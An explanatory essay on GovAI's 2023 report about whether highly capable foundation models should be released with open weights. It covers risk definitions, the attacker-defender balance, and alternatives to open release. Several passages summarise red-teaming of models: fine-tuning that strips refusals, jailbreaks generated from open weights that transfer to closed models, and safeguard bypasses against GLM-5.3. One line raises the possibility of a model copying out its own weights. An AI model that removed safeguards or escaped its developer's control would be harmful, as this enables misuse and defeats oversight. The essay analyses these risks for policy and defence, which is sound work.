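# GovAI's 2023 Report on Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models

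## What did the report claim, and what did it mean by "open-source"?

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, examines whether AI developers should let anyone download their most powerful models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published it on 29 September 2023. Its main claim is that some models likely to arrive soon could be so dangerous that their developers should not offer them for free download, at least at first, and should look for other ways to share them. Foundation models are large AI models with general abilities that people can adapt to many tasks. The report's examples include GPT-4, which then powered OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

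Developers made opposite choices that year about whether to release their models openly. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA for download to researchers it had approved. By early March the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, writing for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Meta what risk assessment, if any, it had done before the release. On 18 July, Meta (2023) announced its next model, Llama 2, which was free for research and commercial use with the weights included. Meta argued that openness was "safer" because outside developers could find problems and help fix them. OpenAI and Anthropic instead offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 through an API, which lets users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

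The report has twenty-two authors. Elizabeth Seger, the first author, worked at GovAI and the University of Cambridge, and the others came from institutions including Harvard Law School, a management consultancy's think tank and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim. This matters because the report is firmer in some places than in others.

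### Why "source code" fits AI badly

In ordinary software, the source code is the program as its programmers wrote it, and anyone who has it can read, change and rebuild the program. Since 1998, "open source" has meant software whose licence meets ten criteria, including that it gives free access to the source code, permits derived works, and does not discriminate between users or purposes.

No single part of an AI model corresponds to source code in this sense. Developers first write training code, which sets the model's architecture (its layers and how they connect) and the procedure by which it learns. When they run this code on training data, the procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model performs its training task well. The weights store what the model has learned. A separate program, the inference code, uses the architecture and the weights to turn a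 request into an answer. As Seger and colleagues point out, "source code" could mean the training code, the inference code or both, and a developer can publish either while keeping the weights and the data private.

In practice the weights matter most. The report cites an estimate that the computing to train a leading model cost $10 million to $100 million in 2023, so training code without weights was of real use only to large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups. This barrier falls over time. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, but training an equally powerful model cost about $450,000 by September 2022. Someone who has the weights and the architecture can skip the expense of training. The inference code needed to run the model is easy to write, and ChatGPT could already produce it. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further to change its behaviour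 or abilities. Weights usually fit in a file of under 256 gigabytes, which is easy to copy and share without trace, and the report predicted that leaks like LLaMA's would be frequent.

The report calls a model open-source if anyone can download at least its architecture and trained weights for free, under any licence. The training code and data may stay secret.

The report's definition of "open-source" ignored the licence, which put it at odds with the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that defends the older meaning of the term. In July 2023 the Initiative objected, in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, that Llama 2's licence restricts commercial use by companies with over 700 million monthly users and forbids certain purposes altogether. It argued that nobody can know in advance which uses will be valuable, and gave the example of the Linux kernel, which is used in medical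 devices and rockets because its licence did not limit what people could do with it.

Seger and colleagues concede that Llama 2 is not, strictly speaking, open source. But their subject is misuse, which a licence does little to prevent once the model's weights are public. The developer can hardly track who breaks the terms, and someone planning a serious attack will not worry about breaking them. A later case supports this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

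Defining "open-source" by whether the weights are public therefore seems right for a study of risk, but it works less well for a study of benefits. Much of what people value in open-source software, such as being able to inspect how it was built and rebuild it, requires the code and, for AI, the data too. A model can meet the report's definition without either being public. Özcan and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for this reason, and that is now the usual name for models whose weights anyone can download.

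The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires considerably more: the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data themselves, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this concession remains contested.

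Developers also have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything. The report takes its classification of these options from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which sorted the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example from Solaiman | Open-source in the report's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
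| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | No |
| Gradual or staged | More access at each step | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | Not until the weights are public |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney | No |
| API | Requests from the user's own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 | No |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B | Only if anyone may download them |
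| Fully open | All components | GPT-J, BLOOM | Yes |

Further down the table, outsiders can study a system more thoroughly and its developer has less control over what they do with it. Staged release doesn't quite fit this order, because it is a timetable and the other levels are kinds of access (GPT-2 would count as downloadable today). A system can also move down the table without its developer's consent. Stability AI first gave users hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

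### Which models the warning covers

The report is about "highly capable" foundation models, which perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. It deliberately avoids the more fashionable word "frontier". *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had loosely defined frontier models as those near or above the average ability of the best existing ones, and different from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. On that definition, a model leaves the frontier once enough better ones appear, even though it keeps all its abilities, including any ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has the same problem, because it ties "frontier AI" to whatever is most advanced at the time.

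The term "highly capable" also has a weakness, because the authors attach no score or test to it. GPT-4 arguably met the description already, yet they thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks. High capability is therefore a reason to examine a model closely before release, but it does not by itself make the model too dangerous to open.

That depends on extreme risk, which Seger and colleagues define as a risk of significant physical harm or of disruption to key functions of society. For scale, they cite Shevlane and colleagues, who had in mind tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. The abilities that worry Seger and colleagues include helping non-experts obtain or create biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks with unprecedented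 skill, and producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader. They also mention a more speculative possibility, that a model could copy its own weights out of its developer's control.

The authors also tie the idea to a company policy. Anthropic had published a scale of AI Safety Levels ten days before the report came out, and they write that they are mainly concerned with its third level. A model belongs there if it shows a low level of autonomy, or if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could do without a language model. They placed the best models of 2023 at the second level and expected models to reach the third in the near future.

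The scale is less precise for political disruption than for deaths and dollars, which can be counted, at least afterwards. Shevlane and colleagues' examples of political disruption range from war between states to "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse", and it is hard to imagine a pre-release test that would settle whether a model will cause that kind of erosion. Someone could reasonably accept the report's argument as it applies to biological weapons but reject it for propaganda.

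The report does not cover narrow AI tools, though it does not treat them as harmless. It cites research showing that ordinary drug-discovery software could help design chemical weapons.

### A conditional claim and five recommendations

The report argues that if the risks of opening a particular model outweigh the benefits, its developer should not open it yet. It makes three claims to show that this will sometimes be the case: highly capable models could pose extreme risks, openly releasing them would probably help attackers more than defenders, and less risky methods, such as staged release and structured access (sharing a model through channels the developer controls), can serve many of the same goals. The third claim matters because a benefit that people could get some other way counts for less in favour of open release.

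The "yet" is there because a model too risky to open today might become safe if society builds up defences. Caution appeals largely because a developer who waits can still release the weights later, but cannot get them back once they are released.

Hardly anyone would want to open a model whose risks exceeded its benefits, but people can dispute how soon such models will exist. The report is not quite consistent on this. In a footnote, the authors say they do not think existing models are too risky, and they decline to predict how risky the next generation will be. In the main text, they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks, and they write in their first recommendation that some models "will be" too risky to open. These positions can be reconciled, since a prudent assumption is not a forecast, but the report will seem milder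 to a reader who starts from the footnote than to one who starts from the recommendations. The authors summarize their approach as "make open-source decisions with care", but readers have since disagreed over whether the report amounts to a call for a ban.

They make five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that some highly capable models will be too risky to open, at least at first.
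2. Before opening a highly capable model, its developer should assess the risks rigorously, including what other people could turn the model into by fine-tuning it.
3. Developers should consider less risky routes to the goals of open release, among them staged release, access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight of decisions about AI.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together, in detail, when to release which components of a model.
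5. Governments should oversee open-source models and, where the stakes are high enough, enforce safety measures through means such as liability law, licensing and fines.

### Standards for releasing components

In the fourth recommendation, Seger and colleagues call for standards based on an understanding of what each component, alone or combined with others, allows a person to do. They recommend this because the term "open-source" is ambiguous. If it covers everything from bare weights to a complete package of code, data and documentation, a rule about open-source models will be too crude. It may allow a dangerous combination of components, or restrict harmless ones that researchers could have used.

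Appendix A of the report defines ten kinds of model component and explains what access to each makes possible. Trained weights are useless alone, but with the architecture they let anyone run or fine-tune the model with very little computing power. Optimised hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers, which developers find by expensive trial and error) let others train a better model on the same budget. The safety code, which blocks harmful requests, shows how the developer tried to prevent misuse. Retraining the model from its training data also requires the architecture, the training code and the computers. The appendix also covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that engineers at AI companies have and seldom write down.

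The guide does not grade components by danger, and the authors say the full project is much larger than they could attempt. Its entries also suggest a limit to what fine-grained standards can achieve. Most components other than the weights mainly help people who want to train a model themselves, and few can afford to train a leading one. Misuse by everyone else probably depends mainly on whether the weights and architecture are released, so rules about the other components would matter more for protecting research and reproducibility than for preventing attacks.

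The report suggests several bodies that could write the standards, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Partnership on AI and the Open Source Initiative, which had just begun work on its definition. It also mentions the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded that July, with the caveat that its members had generally not opened their most advanced models. It calls for open-source communities to be at the centre of the work.

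Some of what the report asked for has since happened. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) breaks a model into 17 components, lists acceptable licences for each, and sorts models into three classes. Together with the Open Source Initiative's definition, it gives developers much more precise terms than they had in 2023. But both measure how complete and how free a release is, so publishing more always counts as better. Seger and colleagues had asked for a standard under which developers should sometimes withhold a component. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model's weights, and noted that one company could freely publish a kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release openly.

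## Why did the authors expect open release to help attackers more than defenders?

Openness has a good security record in ordinary software. When anyone can read a program's code, more people look for its flaws, and developers can usually fix the ones they hear about. Seger and colleagues doubted that the same would be true of powerful AI models, partly because of what a person can do with a downloaded copy.

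### What a downloaded copy allows

A developer that offers a model through an API can refuse requests, watch how customers use the model and close their accounts. It has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer, and people who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. In 2023, Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent people from removing them.

People who hold the weights can also add abilities by fine-tuning the model. They might restore an ability that the developer had trained away, or strengthen a weak one. The developer can inspect the training examples when customers fine-tune through an API, but not when people fine-tune their own copies. Adding abilities is harder than removing safeguards, and takes a suitable dataset, computing power and roughly the knowledge taught in a graduate course in machine learning. Since it can be done, though,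 tests on the released version can't show the most that the model could do after further fine-tuning.

Releasing one model's weights can make other models easier to attack too. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate attacks automatically, and the same attacks worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights were secret. A company that keeps its model closed may therefore bear some of the risk of another company's release. The example also counts a little in favour of openness, since the closed models' developers could learn of the weakness from the published research.

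Finally, nobody can recall released weights, so people can keep using an open model even if its developer later finds that it is unusually useful to fraudsters. The developer of a closed model could respond by restricting or withdrawing the model.

Besides weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda, the authors were concerned about scams and state surveillance. They acknowledged that people also misuse closed models, but argued that open release lowers the barriers to misuse.

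### How cheap it is to run a finished model

The shortage of people with the skill and hardware to run a leading model may limit misuse, but Seger and colleagues argue that the skills are spreading and that running a model costs far less than training it. Meta reported that training Llama-2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model, took 1,720,320 chip-hours on A100s, then the standard chips for AI. At $1 to $2 per chip-hour, that comes to between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Running the model takes only two A100s, which are enough to hold its 129 gigabytes, and costs about $4 an hour at about $2 per chip. The training budget would therefore pay for roughly 49 to 98 years of continuous use.

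The calculation leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, so it probably understates the advantage of starting from someone else's weights. But $4 an hour buys only small-scale use. Flooding a social network with propaganda would cost much more, while an attacker who needs a single flaw in a power grid's software might need only a few good answers.

The hardware figures are also out of date. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). That is forty times as many as Llama-2-70B has, and too many to fit on two A100s. Running a model of this size privately is expensive, but it still costs far less than training one.

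### A software flaw and a model flaw compared

To judge whether a release helps attackers or defenders more, Seger and colleagues use a framework from Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which was written after OpenAI delayed publishing the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019. Critics of the delay argued, much as people do about software flaws, that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders need to see an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy gives poor protection. Shevlane and Dafoe examined when those arguments hold, and Seger and colleagues condense their answer into five factors.

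The table applies the factors to a bug that lets intruders take over a web server and to a weakness that lets users of an open model get past its refusals.

| Factor | Bug in a web server | Weakness in an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession: would people have the knowledge without publication? | Probably. New bugs turn up constantly and attackers can find them unaided | Less likely. Few can train such a model, and without the weights they can only probe it from outside |
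| Capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge | An attacker must turn a description of the bug into a working attack | The weights are ready to run, and many people know enough to fine-tune them |
| Resources for finding solutions | The vendor and outside programmers can work on a repair | More people can study the model, but the research takes time and computing power |
| Availability of solutions | Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the bug completely | Repairs are usually partial |
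| Cost of spreading solutions | Automatic updates deliver the patch, and a website can apply it at once | The developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded |

Fixes to models are partial because researchers understand little about how models work internally and may be unable to find the cause of a failure. Some faults, such as bias, come from the training data as a whole. In this respect, models are more like locks than web servers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so publishing the method gave building owners little they could easily act on.

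They also point out that publication most helps attackers who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Judging by the cost figures, this group is probably large for AI models, because many more people can afford to run or fine-tune a model than to train one.

The table considers only repairs to the model, but the systems that attackers target can sometimes be repaired too. If someone uses an open model to break into a hospital's network, they are exploiting an ordinary bug in the hospital's software, which the supplier can patch (if the hospital installs the patch). There is no comparable patch against a new virus. The factors therefore seem to favour attackers more in biology than in hacking, and an overall verdict on "open-source AI" hides this difference.

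Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, because the balance between attackers and defenders will vary with the model, its use and the components released, and because better defences may emerge. They do maintain that opening AI models favours attackers more than opening software does. This could be true even if openness in AI helps defenders on balance, as long as it helps them less than openness in software does. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security effects, not economic growth, scientific progress or the other benefits of publishing, so even a clear advantage for attackers would not settle whether to release a model.

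### Flaws that spread and stay unfixed

Open release can also cause unintended harm. Other developers use a foundation model in ways its makers never tested, fine-tune it, or connect it to other tools. AutoGPT, for instance, let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write their own follow-up prompts to pursue a goal over many steps. Each new product can inherit the original model's biases and weaknesses, and fine-tuning can bring back a flaw that the first developer had fixed.

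Even with ordinary open-source software, developers who build on a program fail to install its patches more often than not, and many users don't know that their version is out of date. Users of AI models may also have a reason to refuse an update, because a safety update often removes something the model could do, whereas a software patch generally leaves its user better off. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who make nude art with an image generator. If a new version blocks this, they will want to keep the old one, whatever other flaws it has, and may prefer not to report those flaws. People with harmful aims have even less reason to update. A developer that serves the model through an API avoids most of these problems because it can change the model for all its users at once.

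### Testing what others could turn the model into

These arguments explain the report's second recommendation, that developers consider what others could turn a model into. The risk assessment should cover how easily people could remove the safeguards and share "uncensored" copies, and how much fine-tuning could increase dangerous abilities. The outside experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour should therefore be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

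OpenAI carried out a study of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this describes only the released version. They instead took the role of a skilled group of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They reduced the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0% without harming its general abilities, then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

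Wallace and colleagues compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests run by OpenAI and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The hacking training achieved little, as that version stayed below o3 and no model got through the simulated computer networks without hints. They concluded that the release would add little risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

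Wallace and colleagues may have overstated gpt-oss's lead over rival open models, because they did not give those models the same hostile training and so underestimated what the models could do. A better-equipped attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did, since they used fairly simple tools and had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

The refusals failed, as Seger and colleagues would have predicted. The release was defensible because the underlying model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, but this defence gets weaker with each generation of models. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

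### Keeping dangerous abilities out of the model

The second recommendation also includes the suggestion that, when safeguards are easy to remove, it is better for the model never to have the worrying ability. Stability AI had already done this with Stable Diffusion. It relied on a safety filter in the first version, then removed inappropriate images from the training data of later ones.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons. They first searched every training document for a list of keywords, and over 90% contained too few to need a further check. In one version of the filter, a small program trained on expert-labelled examples then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Running it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version removed every document the keywords had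 flagged, about 8% of the main training text.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and tested them with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not lower their scores on other subjects.

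The filtered models also resisted hostile fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the weights), using about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, but the models recovered little of the knowledge. Earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps at most. Circuit breaking, the strongest alternative they tested, quickly lost its effect even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

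This is the best evidence that some safeguards on an open model can last, but it has limits. The hostile training took about 17 hours on two chips, so the computing power needed to train for longer would hardly stop anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, since the harmless dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. The filtered models could also answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which a search tool might supply. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once. That failure may be less serious than it sounds, because someone who can find the passage can also read it without the model.

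Filtering probably works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can keep a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of its training documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

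Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the model is Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier reports that during this extra training, the model became steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

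The company measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, while Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The extra training therefore added 57 points, and the cuts removed about a sixth of that gain.

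The cuts probably did so little for two reasons. Kimi K3 presumably kept what it had already learned about software flaws, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had filtered from the start. Breaking into software also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to win back the lost 9.5 points, which developers should find out under the second recommendation. People can't count on refusals to make up the difference either, because British and American government institutes found that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

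Moonshot defends the release mainly by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It says the model is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months, so releasing its weights does not extend what AI can do in hacking. It adds that defenders need such tools too, for example to check old code that rarely gets a security review. OpenAI also justified releasing gpt-oss partly by what other open models could already do. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that researchers should set such comparisons aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every developer only has to stay behind somebody else, open models can become steadily more dangerous without any single release looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn of this too, and advise developers to weigh a model's absolute risk as well. K3.1 Pro meets Moonshot's own condition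 for release, and it solves more than twice as many of the hacking tasks as the model it replaced.

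## Can the proposed alternatives deliver the benefits of open release?

Seger and colleagues examine three benefits of open release: outsiders can check an open model for faults, more people can contribute to progress, and control over the technology spreads beyond a few companies. They propose other ways to pursue each benefit, but concede that these may not make up for everything lost without open release.

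### Staged release

Far more people can examine an open model than its developer could employ. Seger and colleagues think this matters more for unexpected behaviour than for simple bugs, such as a faulty login, which the developer can easily fix once someone reports them. People sometimes discover new abilities months after a model's release by finding a clever prompt or connecting the model to other software.

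One alternative is staged release, in which the developer offers successively larger versions of the model through an API, watches how people use each one, and adds protections before releasing the next. The precedent is GPT-2's staged release in 2019, during which research institutions studied the model's biases and ways to detect text it generated. If a developer has to add many protections between stages, Seger and colleagues consider this a solid sign that people would misuse an open version, because they could remove its protections. They acknowledge that staged release delays the model's benefits and lets competitors win customers during the wait, unless regulation makes those competitors wait too.

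The method may also reveal less than hoped. "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" itself notes that large models can have abilities that smaller versions lack, so a harmless small model is weak evidence that the next size up is harmless. People who use a model through an API also know that the developer can watch them, so they may behave differently with a private copy.

In 2026, Anthropic staged a release by audience instead of model size. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. Just Security counted 11 founding partners,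 including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 further organisations. The participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, for the public, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*.

Anthropic's staged release let defenders work with a full-strength model before the public had anything similar. Releasing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, would not have allowed this. But Anthropic's last stage was hosted use, whereas OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's full weights. Under the test that Seger and colleagues propose, Fable 5's need for safeguards is a reason not to publish its weights.

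Sceptics doubted that Mythos Preview needed such caution. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so we can infer little from its launch about what people would have done with the weights.

Developers of open models can also release in stages. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 only after two weeks of safety testing with vetted security partners. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launching the model. Two weeks is enough time to run tests but hardly enough for the rest of the world to repair its software. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64%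 and 100% of the time. Their employer competes with Z.ai, but the result fits other researchers' findings on open models' refusals.

### Auditors, red teams and bounties

Developers can also give selected outsiders more access than ordinary users have. Before GPT-4's release, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested it for dangerous abilities, largely by red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Red teams can do much of this through an API. Examiners who need to fine-tune the model could use a more flexible API or a gated download, which lets vetted recipients run the weights on their own computers. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that gated copies may leak, as LLaMA's did.

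Safety bounties reward anyone who reports a new failure in a model. OpenAI offered $20,000 in API credits in a trial with ChatGPT and received over 1,500 submissions. These revealed little that its own red teams had not already found, though they showed which attacks people tried most often. One trial with small prizes isn't enough to judge how useful bounties are. Adding testers may help only if they can look deeper into the model, and Seger and colleagues say it is unclear how much having only API access limits testers.

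The report raises a greater concern about developers choosing friendly auditors. It suggests that governments consider requiring audits of large and potentially dangerous models, and that auditors publish their findings or share them with a government overseer.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave an outside auditor more access than most of these proposals call for, though it still chose the auditor. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish all the safety evidence because some would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

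The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which nobody could have learned from downloaded weights. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

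METR was also able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This kind of access can therefore produce real criticism, but readers have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see. Anyone who doubts a test of an open model can download the model and repeat the test. Irene Solaiman, whose levels of access the 2023 report used, is now policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face. She said of Anthropic's announcement that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish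 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

### Access for builders and researchers

Seger and colleagues divide progress into three kinds. Integration progress means finding new uses for a model and building it into products. Safety progress comes from research into making AI reliable, and capability progress means making models more powerful.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" argues that openness helps most with integration, because developers who have the weights can adapt a model to their task and test it thoroughly inside the finished product. One substitute is plugins, which connect a closed model to other services and could be reviewed first by the model's developer or an auditor. Another is gated download with "know-your-customer" checks, under which the model's developer vets recipients and records their purpose, past activities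 and funding. Where possible, each copy would carry a unique fingerprint, which might identify who leaked it but wouldn't recover the leaked copy.

These substitutes all require permission. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. They could not use an API. But a model small enough for a phone is probably not what Seger and colleagues mean by "highly capable", so their argument would not apply to it. The people who would lose out are those who need a leading model but can't get approval or can't send their data to its developer.

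The access that safety researchers need depends on their work. Those who measure a model's behaviour can often do so by sending it prompts. Those who try to align it with human preferences usually have to fine-tune it, and those who study its internal workings need to read and change the weights. In 2023, Seger and colleagues expected this last group to gain little from open release of the largest models, because their methods still took too many resources to apply at that scale. Academics also often lacked the computers to run such models.

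Researchers who use a model through an ordinary API may not be able to learn basic facts about it. One team excluded InstructGPT from a comparison with GPT-3 because it could not tell whether OpenAI had built the two models on the same base. Seger and colleagues recommend research APIs that would give trusted researchers more flexible access.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* also warns of "independence by permissions". Even when academics do rigorous work and publish it freely, the developer still steers their research by deciding what kinds of access to grant. Researchers may not know what to ask for, since the developer knows more about the model and has little reason to share everything it knows. The paper suggests that an independent body decide who gets access and how much, and names Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate.

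The Taskforce has since become the AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* listed research among the benefits of open models and noted that some of the institute's own safety work requires access to weights. It added that a provider cannot change or retire a model that people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can therefore repeat an experiment on the same model a year later.

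Seger and colleagues expect openness to do less for progress in AI capabilities, because leading work takes computing power, data and staff that few organisations have. They cite a projection that the cost of computing to train a new foundation model would rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. They also question whether faster progress in capabilities is a benefit, and would count it as one only if it increased the good uses of AI more than the dangers. They suggest funding safety research directly, through large prizes for breakthroughs or a fixed share of the leading companies' profits.

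### What "democratising AI" can mean

Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended opening Stable Diffusion as an alternative to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Companies often call open release "democratising AI". Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the phrase and argue that open release advances some much more than others.

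| What spreads to more people | What open release contributes | What limits it | Other measures they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of AI | A great deal: anyone can study and modify the model | Few can train a leading model, and the original developer can absorb outsiders' improvements | Training, technical support and cloud computing |
| Use of AI | People can adapt a model to their own needs | Most people also need an easy interface | Controlled use of a risky system, such as one for drug discovery, with the products available to all |
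| Profits from AI | Users need not pay the developer, and rivals can build competing products | Rivals lack the money and computing power to match large companies | Taxes, or a promise by companies to give away enormous profits |
| Governance of AI | Little: most of the public gains no say | Decisions stay with developers and governments | Citizens' assemblies, oversight boards and regulation |

These aims can conflict. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Seger described a case in which the public decides democratically that a dangerous model should stay closed, which would spread control over governance but restrict development. Filan suggested, and Seger agreed, that the aims can also support each other, since wide use of ChatGPT had taught people enough about AI to form views on how governments should regulate it.

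The proposed governance measures range from consultation to legal control. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot to represent the population would deliberate on a question such as who should have access to a model. A company could also set up an oversight board with democratically selected members. A stronger measure would be to give a "golden share", which can outvote all other shares, to a trust whose governing committee represents the public. Governments could require companies to get authorisation before releasing a large model.

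### Who holds the keys

Critics of restrictions think the danger is leaving such decisions to a few institutions. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, alongside GovAI's report. Ng accused firms that would rather not compete with open source of trying to convince policymakers that AI was dangerous enough to require licences. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned in 2023 that campaigns about AI's dangers would leave a few companies in control of the technology.

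The objection applies to all the substitutes. A company can ignore a citizens' assembly that has no legal power, cancel a researcher's API access or refuse a gated download. Regulation moves the final decision from the company to the state. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage, and that industry might capture its regulators. They also point out that opening a model is itself a consequential decision, which a private company usually makes alone. That is a fair reply, but the company or the state can withdraw access later only if the model is closed.

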